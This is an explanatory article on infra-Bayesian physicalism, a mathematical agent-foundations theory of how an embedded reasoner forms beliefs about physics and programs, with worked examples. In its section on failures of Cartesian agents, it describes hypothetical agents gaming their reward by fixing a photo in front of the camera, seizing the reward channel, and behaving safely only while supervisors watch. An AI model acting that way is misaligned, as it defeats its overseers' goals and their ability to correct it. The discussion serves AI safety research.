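# Infra-Bayesian physicalism: how an agent could find itself in a world described by physics and computation

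## The problem: a scientific theory does not say which part of the world is you

Infra-Bayesian physicalism is a mathematical theory of how an ideal reasoner could form beliefs about a universe that contains the reasoner, and choose actions in it. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel published the theory in November 2021. Its name combines infra-Bayesianism, their earlier theory of beliefs too vague for exact probabilities, with physicalism, which here means the view that the reasoner is one physical process among others. The work belongs to agent foundations, a branch of AI safety research that studies idealised agents to understand what very capable machines would believe and do.

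Infra-Bayesian physicalism addresses a problem called naturalized induction. Induction is learning from experience what to expect next. *Building Phenomenological Bridges* (Bensinger, 2013) points out that the best formal models of induction do not allow a reasoner to treat its own computations as processes in the world.

### The standard ideal agent

In this literature, an agent is anything that receives observations and chooses actions, and the environment is whatever it interacts with. On each turn, the agent sends out an action, and the environment returns an observation, such as a camera frame, and a number called the reward. The agent tries to make the reward large over time. The history is the record of actions and observations so far, and a policy is a rule that gives an action for every history.

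The agent does not know which environment it faces. It starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each candidate environment before the agent sees any evidence. After each observation, it lowers the probability of the candidates that predicted something else. This is called Bayesian updating. Its conclusions depend on the prior, and the usual guide for choosing one is Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts.

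In 1964 Ray Solomonoff made that advice exact. He considered all computer programs that print a sequence of observations, and gave each program of n bits the weight 2^(−n). This weighting is called the simplicity prior. Soares (2015) explains in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* that there are 2^n possible explanations of length n, so each one must get less weight as n grows. Solomonoff induction discards every program that contradicts the observations so far and predicts the next observation from the weights of the remaining programs. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that these predictions converge to the true probabilities if a computable process generates the observations.

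Marcus Hutter added actions in 2000. In his agent, AIXI, each candidate program reads the agent's actions and prints observations and rewards. AIXI considers every sequence of actions and observations up to a fixed horizon, weights the outcomes by the probabilities of the programs that fit its history so far, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. Suppose that only two programs fit, one of 3 bits and one of 5. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, so their probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. If action A yields a reward of 1 only under the shorter program, and action B yields a reward of 3 only under the longer one, their expected rewards are 0.8 and 0.6, so AIXI takes A. No computer can run the full procedure, because it ranges over all programs, but AIXI is a definition of ideal behaviour against which people can measure real designs.

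The definition assumes that the agent is outside its environment. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call the original AIXI a Cartesian dualist, after Descartes's separation of mind from matter. They compare it to a person playing a video game, who acts on the game only by pressing buttons and is affected by it only through the screen. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, call such a player Alexei. He can treat the game as a function from button presses to pictures, hold every possible game in his head, and never think about himself. They contrast him with Emmy, who can do none of this because she lives inside the world she is trying to change. A Cartesian agent is one that, like Alexei, is separate from its environment and interacts with it only through actions and observations.

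### Why the laws of physics are not enough

Suppose physicists wrote a short program that computes the whole history of the universe. AIXI could not use this program alone as a hypothesis, because AIXI's hypotheses must output camera frames in response to motor commands, and this program outputs the states of quantum fields. The hypothesis would also need to specify where in the universe the camera is, how the matter there determines the pixel values, and how a motor command changes the matter it acts on. This added part of a Cartesian hypothesis is called the bridge rule. It translates physical states into the agent's observations, and the agent's actions into physical changes.

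Physicists rarely notice how much complexity the bridge rule adds, because they apply Occam's razor to the theory alone. A Cartesian agent has to apply it to the theory and the bridge rule together. In an April 2022 interview with Daniel Filan on episode 14 of the podcast AXRP, Kosoy called the translation from quantum fields to what a camera will record "something monstrous", unlike a simple and elegant equation. The agent is therefore applying a prior that favors simple hypotheses to something that is not simple, and Kosoy takes this as a warning that something has gone wrong at the start.

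A toy example from Bensinger shows that the bridge rule also affects which physics an agent ends up with. An agent called Cai sees a sequence of colours, each cyan, magenta or yellow. Cai supposes that it is the middle tile of a three-by-three grid whose tiles are white, black or grey, and it reads each group of four colours as a report on its four neighbours. On one hypothesis the bridge rule is simple (black looks cyan, white looks yellow, grey looks magenta), but the laws by which tiles change need several clauses and exceptions. On a rival hypothesis the only law is that neighbouring grey and white tiles swap shades, but the bridge rule needs an exception, because a grey tile to the north looks as if it were black. Both hypotheses fit everything that Cai has seen, but they disagree about the grid and about which colours Cai will see next.

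So complexity can move between the physics and the bridge, and Bensinger points out that either extreme is absurd. If the bridge can be as complex as we like, the universe could be a single apricot, with a separate rule linking each atom to some elaborate experience. If the bridge must be as simple as possible, the world consists of objects shaped exactly like the agent's mental states. Designers cannot avoid the problem by building in one fixed bridge rule, because they are not certain how the machine's internal states arise from physics, and its hardware may change.

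### What goes wrong

In Kosoy's main example of the damage, someone throws a towel over the camera of a Cartesian AI, and every pixel goes black. The AI may now consider the hypothesis that ordinary physics holds as long as some pixel is lit, but that the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism, takes another value when all of them are dark. A scientist would reject this at once, but for the AI it is a small change to ordinary physics, because "all pixels are black" is very short to state in terms of its observations.

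If, for illustration, the exception takes 20 extra bits to write, the program containing it starts with about a millionth of the weight of ordinary physics. It keeps that share until the camera first goes dark, because the two programs predict every earlier frame equally well. In the language of physics, the same exception would have to specify which atoms make up this camera and which arrangement of charge in them counts as black. If that took 10,000 bits, the share would be 2^(−10,000), which is negligible. Even a one-in-a-million chance does no harm in most decisions, and a single dark frame with physics intact refutes the hypothesis. But the all-red frame is still untested, as is every other event that is easy to describe in pixels and has not yet happened, and a hypothesis can attach any number of strange consequences to each of them. The ease of describing exceptions in pixels also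 favours hypotheses in which the agent lives inside a simulation that someone built to mislead it.

People count it in favour of the theory of evolution, and of some theories of cosmology, that they explain why people exist. A Cartesian agent also cannot reason this way, because its hypotheses assign probabilities to observations given that an agent exists to receive them, and none assigns a probability to the agent's existence. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, note that in the traditional framework nothing generates the agent, which simply exists from the first step. Kosoy holds that, for such an agent, events before its own beginning are not even defined. That seems too strong, since a program that prints the agent's observations may well compute billions of years of history before printing the first one, and the agent can learn about evolution from fossils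 like anybody else. But it cannot use its own existence as evidence. In Bensinger's example of such evidence, a person who longs to have children could infer from that longing alone that they might have an evolved mind and live in a universe where minds evolve.

Values are also a problem. AIXI's reward is part of its observations, so it can care only about what comes through its input channel. Soares imagines an agent that receives reward whenever smiling human faces appear on its video feed. A capable agent would put a photograph of smiling faces in front of the camera and make sure it stayed there. Having a person give the reward by hand does not solve this, because the agent then has a reason to seize control of whatever delivers the reward. People, however, can care about things they never observe. In the interview with Filan, Kosoy mentions caring about the suffering of a person one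 never sees.

We could define the goal over the world instead of the video feed, but then we need something similar to a bridge rule to connect the goal to the agent's hypothesis. Soares uses a simple goal as an example, which is to make as much diamond as possible, where diamond means carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. The agent's hypothesis is an arbitrary program together with a list of actions and observations. Nothing in it is labeled "carbon", and if the true physics is quantum mechanics, the atoms in the definition correspond only roughly to anything in the program. Soares calls the task of finding these atoms in the program "ontology identification".

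A Cartesian agent also cannot represent its own creation, alteration or destruction. Orseau and Ring describe it as immortal and unable, even in principle, to predict that someone will change its code. They warn that an agent that ignores the possibility of outside changes to its memory or its computer may tend toward highly risky behaviour. Bensinger's dialogue *The Problem with AIXI* (2014) illustrates why punishments may not train the danger away. In it, supervisors punish an AIXI more and more as it nears the edge of a cliff. The agent correctly suspects that the punishments come from the supervisors and will stop when they leave, so it learns nothing about the fall itself. Self-improvement fails for a similar reason, since the agent cannot grasp that an upgrade would alter its future actions.

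Soares gives a clearer example, the Heating Up game. A box holds ten prizes. An agent may take one, for a reward of 1, or crack the box open and take all ten, for a reward of 10. Cracking it requires a very long computation, which produces heat. If a thermometer shows that the agent is too hot, the box destroys its contents. The reward therefore depends on how the agent thinks as well as on what it does. A Cartesian environment cannot express this, because it receives only the agent's actions. To analyse the game, we must find the agent inside the world and ask what that machinery could have done.

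The last problem is that the agent is too large to fit in any world it considers. AIXI is uncomputable, and it considers only environments that a program can compute or at least approximate from below, which excludes any world with an AIXI in it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that if the environment contains a second AIXI, the true environment is not among the first one's hypotheses. Smaller agents have the same problem. Soares considers a limited Solomonoff inductor that admits only programs below a certain length that run for at most t steps per turn. To consider them all, the inductor itself must run for more than t steps per turn. Any world that contains it must also run for more than t steps per turn, so the inductor excludes all such worlds and gives probability zero to its own existence.

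The assumption that fails here is realizability, which means that the prior gives the true environment at least some probability. Demski and Garrabrant explain that without it, a Bayesian still predicts nearly as well as the best of its hypotheses. Its total logarithmic loss exceeds that of a hypothesis with prior probability p by at most log(1/p). But its beliefs may swing back and forth forever, its probabilities may not match real frequencies, and its picture of causes may be wrong. The known proofs that AIXI acts well, as opposed to predicting well, all assume realizability. An agent that is part of the world and smaller than it cannot make that assumption in the ordinary way.

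### Attempts before 2021

Orseau and Ring made the first formal attempt in 2012, giving up the separate agent in two steps. In the first, the environment can read and rewrite the agent's code and memory, but an outside machine still runs the code. In the second, the environment runs the code too, and the agent is just a string of bits on one of the environment's tapes. The equations no longer contain actions or observations. The value of an initial string is the expected utility of everything the environment goes on to do with it. Their example is a pattern of cells in a cellular automaton, a grid world with simple local laws. The pattern scores 1 for every step on which a certain part of it, its "heart", survives. Stray moving patterns can destroy the heart, so the best initial pattern is one that learns to dodge them.

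This definition covers creation, damage and death, but not learning from the inside. Soares objects that someone must first supply a probability distribution that already describes the environment, which is what a theory of induction should explain. Demski and Garrabrant say the framework relies on a superintelligent designer who stands outside reality and picks an agent to put into it. Wyeth and Hutter grant that the framework seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence.

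The name "naturalized induction" comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley where Kosoy was later a research associate. Bensinger described the problem in a series of essays beginning in 2013, working from notes by MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares then took up Orseau and Ring's framework in *Problems of Self-Reference in Self-Improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2014). They showed that, in one model based on formal logic, if an agent regards its future selves as ordinary parts of the environment, its reasoning can lead it to put off an important task for ever.

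In a 2015 report, Soares asked what a solution would have to contain, using Solomonoff's work as a model. Solomonoff had specified a set of possible environments, a distribution that favors the simpler ones, and a way to score predictions. All three are unsettled for an agent inside the world. The set should presumably consist of environments that contain the agent's algorithm, but nobody had defined what it means for a world to contain an algorithm. The set must also include the real world, whose physics may differ from what anyone expects. It is also unclear what "simple" means for a whole possible reality, and how to score predictions when the world can affect the agent's internals.

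By 2019, Demski and Garrabrant were treating naturalized induction as one problem in a larger field they called embedded agency, which also includes decision theory for agents that may have copies, trust between an agent and its successors, and conflict between an agent's own parts. They described Bensinger's proposal for the bridge problem, in which the agent keeps its self-knowledge, its hypotheses about the universe and a hypothesis connecting the two. They wondered whether this was the right structure, and remarked that it is certainly not how anyone imagines babies learn.

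Researchers at MIRI stayed closer to AIXI and built a version with access to a "reflective oracle", an idealised device that answers questions about machines that themselves use the device, and randomises where a definite answer would produce a paradox. Such an agent can consider worlds that contain agents like itself, which removes the problem of size, though it still needs unlimited computing power. Wyeth and Hutter consider this approach excellent and perhaps underrated. They also warn that people have asserted the failures of AIXI-like agents more often than they have proved them. They studied a version of AIXI that predicts its actions and observations together, as one sequence. They proved that it can fail to learn an environment that repeats each action back if an adversary picks the actions, but they do not know whether the agent's own choices would ever lead to the same failure.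 A slightly different normalisation of the probabilities lets the agent learn every deterministic environment, even against the adversary. The need for a bridge rule is more certain than these failures, because it follows from the form of a Cartesian hypothesis.

### The proposal of 2021

Kosoy and Appel responded by changing that form. A physicalist agent's hypotheses describe the whole universe from no one's viewpoint, with no slot for an agent and no mention of cameras or motors. The agent knows its own source code, the program that takes a history and returns an action, and it searches the universe each hypothesis describes for places where this program runs. If the hypothesis is true and the program runs on a certain history in that universe, the agent should expect to experience that history. If the program runs nowhere in it, the agent can more or less ignore the hypothesis, as Kosoy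 told Filan. The same search works for every hypothesis, so none needs its own bridge rule. To make this precise, Kosoy and Appel had to define what it means for a universe to run a program, a definition Soares had found missing in 2015. They also needed a kind of belief that an agent can hold about a world too large for it to model in full.

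## Imprecise beliefs about physics and about the outputs of programs

A physicalist agent is smaller than its universe, so it cannot assume realizability, which means that one of its hypotheses is exactly true. An infra-Bayesian agent therefore uses hypotheses that describe some features of the world and assign no probabilities to the rest.

### Why one probability distribution is not enough

Kosoy's usual example, which she discussed with Filan, is an endless sequence of bits. The even-numbered bits follow some regular pattern, and the odd-numbered bits come from something the agent cannot model. Kosoy argues that a Bayesian agent that is wrong about the odd bits, for example because it treats them as coin flips, may fail to learn about the even ones too.

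Suppose the agent has two hypotheses. Under the first, each even bit is 0 with probability 0.6 and each odd bit is a fair coin flip. Under the second, each even bit is a fair coin flip and each odd bit is 0 with probability 0.6. The first hypothesis is right about the even bits, but both are wrong about the odd bits, two thirds of which are 0. After 300 bits of each kind, the agent has seen, say, 180 zeros among the even bits and 200 among the odd. This evidence favours the second hypothesis by a factor of (0.6/0.4)^20, or about 3,300. As the agent sees more bits, it becomes more certain of the second hypothesis, which is wrong about the even bits, because that hypothesis is closer to the truth about the odd bits.

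In other cases the predictions never settle. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (2025), an introduction to infra-Bayesianism, describes an agent that assumes a sequence comes from flipping a coin with an unknown bias, and starts out considering every bias equally likely. After h heads in n flips, it expects heads next with probability (h + 1)/(n + 2). But the sequence is one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. After the eight tails, the agent has seen 5 heads in 15 flips and gives heads a probability of 6/17, about 0.35, but the next sixteen flips are all heads. At the end of every long run, the agent gives a probability of about 2/3 to the outcome that has just been repeating, and the other outcome then comes up for twice as many flips.

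A larger prior could include this sequence, but no prior that an agent can use includes everything, because its hypotheses must take less computation than the agent itself. In an earlier interview with Filan, Kosoy said that Bayesian agents therefore have a "dogmatic belief" that the world has low computational complexity. They give this false belief probability one. Another reason an agent cannot have a perfect model of itself is that it could look up the model's prediction of its next action and do the opposite.

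A reader's comment on *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* questions how much this matters, because a learner can sometimes identify a hypothesis that it could never evaluate. For example, an unknown function might take a network and return either the size of the largest group of points that are all connected, or the size of the largest group in which no two are connected. Both are very hard to compute for large networks. But the learner can tell which function it is by submitting a network of n points in which every pair is connected, since the first function would return n and the second would return 1. A reply grants the point but calls such examples contrived. It argues that no set of hypotheses that people could write down, and that an agent could feasibly learn, is at all likely to contain an exact description of the real universe. That is enough for Kosoy's purposes,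 since non-realizability only requires that the true universe be missing from the set.

### Beliefs as sets

An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can describe only the even bits. It is the set of all probability distributions in which the even bits behave in the stated way, whatever the odd bits do. The odd bits may be uncomputable. The agent has a prior over several such sets, and if the real world lies in one of them, the agent can learn this and use it. Within a set, no distribution counts as more likely than another. Economists use the term Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, for uncertainty that no single distribution expresses.

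The agent chooses the action with the smallest worst-case expected loss. Suppose it knows only that the chance of rain is between 0.3 and 0.45. Going out without an umbrella means a loss of 10 if it rains and 0 if it stays dry, while carrying one means a loss of 4 either way. Without the umbrella, the expected loss is between 3 and 4.5. Since 4.5 is more than 4, the agent takes the umbrella. A Bayesian who averaged the interval to 0.375 would expect a loss of 3.75 without the umbrella and leave it at home. Which distribution is worst depends on the action. For a trader who stocks up on umbrellas and loses money on dry days, it is the one with the lowest chance of rain.

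Kosoy and Appel use ultracontributions, which are slightly more general than sets of distributions. A contribution assigns outcomes non-negative weights that sum to at most 1, so a probability distribution is a contribution whose weights sum to exactly 1. An ultracontribution is a non-empty set of contributions that is closed (it includes its boundary) and convex (it includes every mixture of its members). If it includes a contribution, it must also include every contribution that gives no outcome more weight than that one does.

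With two outcomes, rain and dry, we can draw each contribution as a point (a, b), where a is the weight on rain and b the weight on dry. All contributions together form a triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The belief about rain is the part of this triangle with corners (0, 0), (0.45, 0), (0.45, 0.55), (0.3, 0.7) and (0, 0.7). Its sloping edge, from (0.45, 0.55) to (0.3, 0.7), is the original interval of probabilities, and the rest consists of smaller contributions.

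For an ultracontribution Θ and a loss L, the worst-case expected loss is

Θ(L) = max over θ in Θ of Σ θ(i) L(i),

where θ is a contribution and the sum runs over the outcomes i. Mixtures never change this maximum, because a mixture of two contributions cannot have a higher expected loss than the worse of the two. Smaller contributions do not change it either, as long as losses are never negative. They become useful when the agent makes an assumption, because the missing weight can then represent possibilities that the assumption excludes.

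Total uncertainty about a set of outcomes is the ultracontribution that contains every contribution on that set. In the weather example, it is the whole triangle. The worst-case expected loss is then the largest loss of any outcome, which is 10 without the umbrella.

An agent that uses a set of distributions can also make choices that would not be optimal under any single distribution. In an example from *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, Omega, a very good predictor, asks one of two yes-no questions. The answers are independent, and each is equally likely to be yes or no. The player can decline or bet on an answer, winning 1.1 if it is right and losing 1 if it is wrong. Bob is a Bayesian. Whatever his distribution over the answers and Omega's choice of question, either "yes" or "no" has at least an even chance of being right, so the bet seems worth at least 0.05 to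 him and he takes it. But Omega predicts his replies and, if he would get either question wrong, asks one that he would get wrong. He would be right on both questions only a quarter of the time, so he loses 0.475 per round on average. Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, has a set that includes every way Omega might choose the question. Whatever replies she plans, she would expect a loss under some distribution in the set, so she declines.

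### What infra-Bayesianism added to an older rule

The rule of judging an action by its worst expected result over a set of distributions is older than infra-Bayesianism. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler derived it from axioms about preferences in 1989, and it is well known in the field of imprecise probability. Kosoy told Filan that the main novelty of infra-Bayesianism is that it connects this field to reinforcement learning, the theory of agents that learn by acting.

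An agent may abandon its own plan if it learns in the obvious way, by updating each distribution in the set separately. The plan with the best worst case often hedges between several possible courses of events. Once one of them has happened, an agent that forgets the others no longer has a reason to hedge. Infra-Bayesian updating prevents this by attaching two numbers to each distribution. One is how probable the agent's present situation was in advance, and the other is the utility it expected in the situations that did not come about. In her 2022 interview with Filan, Kosoy acknowledges that Gilboa and Schmeidler had already described an equivalent update rule, though in terms of preferences between policies.

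To learn, the agent uses a prior over sets of environments where a Bayesian agent would use a prior over single environments. Researchers hope to prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the true set allows, but *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* calls the general guarantees so far "pretty weak".

The theory also handles environments that predict the agent. In Newcomb's problem, Omega offers two boxes, and the agent may take the first alone or both. The first box contains a million dollars if Omega predicted that the agent would take it alone, and is otherwise empty. The second contains $1,000. An infra-Bayesian agent can adopt a hypothesis that has Knightian uncertainty about the prediction but rules out false predictions. Outcomes with a false prediction then get no weight, so they can never be the worst case. The worst case is then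 a million dollars for taking the first box alone and $1,000 for taking both, so the agent takes the first box alone.

This fails in a variant with a transparent first box, which Omega fills only if it predicts that the agent would take only that box on seeing it full. If Omega wrongly expects the agent to take both, it leaves the first box empty, and nothing ever proves the prediction false, so the bad outcome stays in the set. The method works again if there is a small chance that the box is full regardless of the prediction. An agent can get the same effect by occasionally acting at random, but Kosoy finds this a little hacky and knows of no deep justification for it.

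### A joint belief about programs and physics

Infra-Bayesian physicalism applies these sets to two subjects at once, the state of the physical world and the outputs of programs. An agent can know every line of a program and still be unsure what it outputs, because the agent lacks the time or memory to run it. Uncertainty that comes from limited computation rather than missing information is called logical uncertainty. Kosoy had already designed infra-Bayesian agents that could reduce it by learning facts about programs from experience, using a computer that they treated as part of their environment.

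Let R be a finite set of programs under consideration, and Σ the set of outputs they can have. A computational universe y assigns an output to every program in R, and Γ is the set of all such assignments. With three programs that each output 0 or 1, Γ has 2³ = 8 elements. Only one of them is correct, and the agent may not know which. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025), which revises the theory, gives examples of what a program might compute, including the product 7×9, whether 13,872,901,381 is prime, and how a precise simulation of someone's brain would respond to a kiss in a thunderstorm. R must also include the agent's own source code, with each possible history as input.

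Filan suggested a program that checks the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that was still open when he and Kosoy spoke. (Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a computer-checked proof in November 2026.) Kosoy replied that no single program can run through all the cases and report the answer. But a program can check the cases up to a finite limit, and an agent can be uncertain about the output of each such check.

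Some programs run forever without any output, and no general method can identify them all. Kosoy and Appel let every y assign outputs to these programs anyway. These outputs are fictional, but the agent never receives evidence about them, so it remains uncertain whether each one is 0 or 1.

Each hypothesis also has its own set Φ of physical states. A physical state x is a complete, timeless description of the physical world, so it covers a whole history rather than one moment. One hypothesis may describe the world in terms of particles and another in terms of quantum fields. In a toy case from *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, Φ is the set of all histories of a square grid of two-state cells. Even a three-by-three grid followed for two steps has 2^18 = 262,144 histories.

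A physicalist hypothesis Θ is an ultracontribution on pairs (y, x). It is a joint belief about programs and physics, and how it links the two matters as much as what it implies about each alone.

Suppose that someone types 7×9 into a calculator, and the agent knows only that the product is 56 or 63 and that the screen will show one of these numbers. This gives four pairs of a product and a display. If the agent trusts the calculator, Θ is total uncertainty about the two matching pairs, (56, 56) and (63, 63). The agent is totally uncertain about both the product and the display, but the highest probability of a mismatch anywhere in Θ is 0. If the agent saw no link between the product and the display, and were totally uncertain about both, all four pairs would be possible and the highest probability of a mismatch would be 1. For a calculator that makes a mistake one time in a hundred, it is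 0.01.

Kosoy calls such a link entanglement, in a sense unrelated to quantum physics. It lets the agent learn the product by seeing 63 on the screen, or predict what the screen will show by working out the product. If the calculator is switched off, the screen is blank whatever the product is, so there is no entanglement. Such differences determine which facts about programs are physically present in the theory, and these are called the manifest facts, α.

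Filan asked whether someone has to specify by hand which physical situations correspond to which programs. Kosoy answered that the prior should include hypotheses with every kind of entanglement between programs and physics, and some with none, and that evidence should then narrow them down. The prior should also favour simple hypotheses, since Occam's razor is the whole reason for describing the world from no one's viewpoint. The 2021 theory does not define such a prior. Kosoy thinks it would not be hard to adapt Solomonoff's prior by letting each program consult an oracle, an outside source of answers about which the agent has Knightian uncertainty. Until someone does this, the claim that simple hypotheses will link programs to physics in the right way remains an assumption.

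### Assuming that a program has a particular output

The agent must also be able to ask what the world would be like if a program had a certain output. To assume that a program outputs 0, the agent keeps only the contributions in Θ that give zero weight to every other output of that program. Unlike ordinary conditioning, this does not scale the remaining weights up to sum to 1.

Suppose the agent trusts the calculator, and its loss is 10 if the calculator displays 56 and 0 if it displays 63. The table shows what happens if the agent assumes that 7×9 is 56, starting from three beliefs about the product.

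| Belief about the product | Largest weight left on 56 | Worst-case expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Total uncertainty | 1 | 10 |
| Even odds of 56 and 63 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Certainty that it is 63 | 0 | 0 |

If the product were 56, the agent would certainly lose 10, and only total uncertainty gives that answer. With the other beliefs, some or all of the weight disappears, and the missing weight adds nothing to the expected loss. The less the agent believed the assumption, the better the assumption therefore looks. An agent that chose actions by assuming outputs of its own program would then favour whatever it thought itself least likely to do. So the agent needs Knightian uncertainty about a program's output before it can sensibly ask what would follow from that output.

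### The charge of pessimism

An agent that always considers the worst case seems to treat the world as an enemy. In 1975, the economist John Harsanyi made the classic version of this objection against the philosopher John Rawls. He argued that anyone who took such a rule seriously could never cross a street, because a car might hit them. Kosoy told Filan that infra-Bayesianism is "sort of pessimistic", as if the agent were playing a game in which the world gains whatever the agent loses.

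But the agent considers the worst case only within each hypothesis, and then takes an average across hypotheses, weighted by the prior. Suppose that being hit by a car has a loss of 100,000 and staying at home has a loss of 1. On a hypothesis that limits the chance of an accident to one in a million and leaves everything else about the traffic open, the worst-case expected loss of crossing is 0.1, so the agent crosses. Suppose the agent also gives a weight of 0.001 to total uncertainty about everything. On that hypothesis, the worst-case loss is 100,000 for both actions, since the roof could fall in at home. This adds 100 to the expected loss of each action and leaves the choice unchanged.

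The objection still applies to lopsided hypotheses. Suppose the agent gives the same weight of 0.001 to the hypothesis that home is safe but anything may happen on the street. This adds 100 to the loss from crossing and almost nothing to the loss from staying, so the agent stays at home, as it would unless the weight were below about nine in a million. Safe crossings by other people do not refute this hypothesis, since it allows for them. Whether an infra-Bayesian agent behaves sensibly therefore depends heavily on which sets its prior favours.

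If a coin flip chose the question in Omega's bet, Ingrid would give up an expected gain of 0.05 per round by declining. If Omega chose it to defeat her, she would avoid an expected loss of 0.475. With both hypotheses in her prior, she bets only if the coin flip has a weight above about 0.905. She could avoid this caution by averaging over each set, but Kosoy objects that any average turns her back into a Bayesian, whose guarantees hold only if the world matches something in the prior. With the worst-case rule, her expected result is at least as good as the worst case she planned for, as long as the real world lies somewhere in the set.

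## The bridge transform: what it means for the universe to run a program

A physicalist hypothesis links the outputs of programs to the state of the physical world, but it does not state which programs the universe runs. Kosoy and Appel infer this from the links. In Kosoy's informal explanation to Filan, a program outputs 0 or 1, and the hypothesis makes a prediction about physics for each output. If the two predictions are the same, the agent cannot be sure that the program is running. If they have no physical state in common, the program is certainly running. If they partly overlap, the size of the overlap determines the probability that it is running.

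By this test, a working calculator runs 7×9 when someone types it in, and a calculator that is switched off gives no sign of running it. The test depends only on whether the physical world would be different if the output were different. It doesn't matter whether the machine is made of chips or neurons, or what steps it takes to reach its answer.

The bridge transform applies this test to a whole hypothesis. It takes a belief about pairs (y, x), where y is a computational universe and x is a physical state, and returns a belief about triples (y, α, x), where α is the set of manifest facts.

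### Manifest facts

Γ is the set of all computational universes, and α is the subset that the physical world does not rule out. If nothing physical depends on any program, α can be the whole of Γ. Each physical trace of an output removes the universes inconsistent with it, so a smaller α means that more facts about programs are physically present. A program is running if every member of α gives it the same output.

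Suppose two programs, P and Q, each output 0 or 1. Then Γ has four members, 00, 01, 10 and 11, with P's output written first. If nothing depends on Q and a screen shows that P outputs 1, α is {10, 11}. P's output is the same in both members, so P is running, but Q's output differs, so Q is not running. If a second screen then shows that Q outputs 0, α shrinks to {10} and both programs are running.

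A simple program does not run only if many ordinary events never happen. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* considers an α whose members disagree about 7×9. In such a world, nobody ever enters 7×9 into a working calculator, works it out in their head, or arranges 63 objects in a 7 by 9 grid. Nobody does so in the future either, because a physical state covers a whole history.

### The definition of 2021

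For a hypothesis Θ, the bridge transform Br(Θ) is the set of all contributions θ on triples (y, α, x) that meet two conditions.

1. θ gives weight only to triples in which y is a member of α.
2. For every function s from Γ to Γ, the contribution θₛ is a member of Θ, where θₛ(y′, x) is the sum of θ(y, α, x) over all y and α such that s(y) = y′ and y′ is a member of α.

The first condition means that the physical world never rules out the correct outputs. For the second, we replace y by s(y) in every triple, delete the weight of any triple whose new y lies outside its α, and drop α from the triples that remain. The result must be a belief that the hypothesis already allows.

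The second condition expresses the informal test. α containing both y and y′ means that the physical world would look the same if y′ were the correct computational universe. So if we replace y with y′ and leave the physics alone, the hypothesis should still allow the result. If s(y) lies outside α, the exchange is inconsistent with the physical world, so there is nothing to check and the procedure deletes the weight.

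For the trusted calculator, the hypothesis allows only the pairs (56, 56) and (63, 63). The triple with product 63, α = {56, 63} and display 63 would mean that the calculator shows 63 without 7×9 running. If s replaces the product 63 with 56, the result is a product of 56 with a display of 63, which the hypothesis excludes, so the transform excludes the triple. With α = {63}, the procedure deletes the same replacement, and the triple passes. If the calculator is switched off, the triple with product 63, α = {56, 63} and a blank screen also passes, because the hypothesis allows a blank screen with either product.

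When a hypothesis is total uncertainty about a list of pairs, the largest α that can accompany a physical state is the set of all computational universes that the list pairs with that state. Most hypotheses also contain probabilities and need the general definition. That definition specifies the correct answer but is not a practical way to calculate it, because the number of functions s to check grows very quickly. One program with two possible outputs gives four functions, but with three such programs Γ has eight members and there are 8⁸ functions, or about 17 million.

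*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* calls this operation the liberal bridge transform, to distinguish it from the conservative one that it proposes as a replacement.

### A worked example

Suppose there is one program, which outputs 0 or 1, and a lamp that can be red, amber or green. The agent is totally uncertain about the output, but knows how likely each colour is given each output.

| | Red | Amber | Green |
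|---|---|---|---|
| Probability if the output is 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Probability if the output is 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Smaller of the two | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0 |

Here α can be {0}, {1} or {0, 1}, and the program is not running if α is {0, 1}. We want to know the largest weight the transform allows on "not running".

The probability that the program is not running cannot be 1. Suppose it were, and the output were 0. Then θ would give 0.7 to (0, {0, 1}, red) and 0.3 to (0, {0, 1}, amber). If s changes the output from 0 to 1, the result gives weight 0.7 to output 1 with a red lamp. The hypothesis gives that pair at most 0.2, so θ fails the second condition.

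*Infra-Bayesian Physicalism Proofs Part I* states the second condition in an equivalent form that makes the exact limit easier to find. Let g assign a loss between 0 and 1 to every pair (y, x). For every g and every s, the expected loss after the replacement and deletion must be at most Θ(g), the worst-case expected loss under the original hypothesis.

To bound the weight on "not running and red", let s replace every output by 1, and let g be 1 for the pair (1, red) and 0 for all other pairs. The replacement keeps every triple with α = {0, 1}, because 1 is in α, so the expected loss is at least the weight on "not running and red". Since Θ(g) is 0.2, that weight is at most 0.2. For amber, the same argument gives a bound of 0.3. For green, we let s replace every output by 0, and the bound is 0. The total weight on "not running" is therefore at most 0.2 + 0.3 + 0 = 0.5.

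The following contribution reaches this limit.

| Output y | Manifest facts α | Lamp x | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | {0, 1} | Red | 0.2 |
| 0 | {0, 1} | Amber | 0.3 |
| 0 | {0} | Red | 0.5 |

All the triples have output 0, so only what s does to 0 matters. If s leaves 0 unchanged, we drop α and get 0.7 on red and 0.3 on amber, which is the first row of probabilities. If s replaces 0 with 1, the procedure deletes the last triple, because 1 is not in {0}. This leaves output 1 with 0.2 on red and 0.3 on amber. These weights sum to only 0.5, but neither is larger than the matching weight in the second row of probabilities, and an ultracontribution contains every contribution smaller than one of its members. So both results are in Θ, and the transform allows this contribution.

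The limit equals 1 minus the total variation distance, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities, here (0.5 + 0 + 0.5)/2 = 0.5. *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism Proofs Part I* proves the same equality for any two distributions over a finite set of physical states, as long as the agent is totally uncertain about the output.

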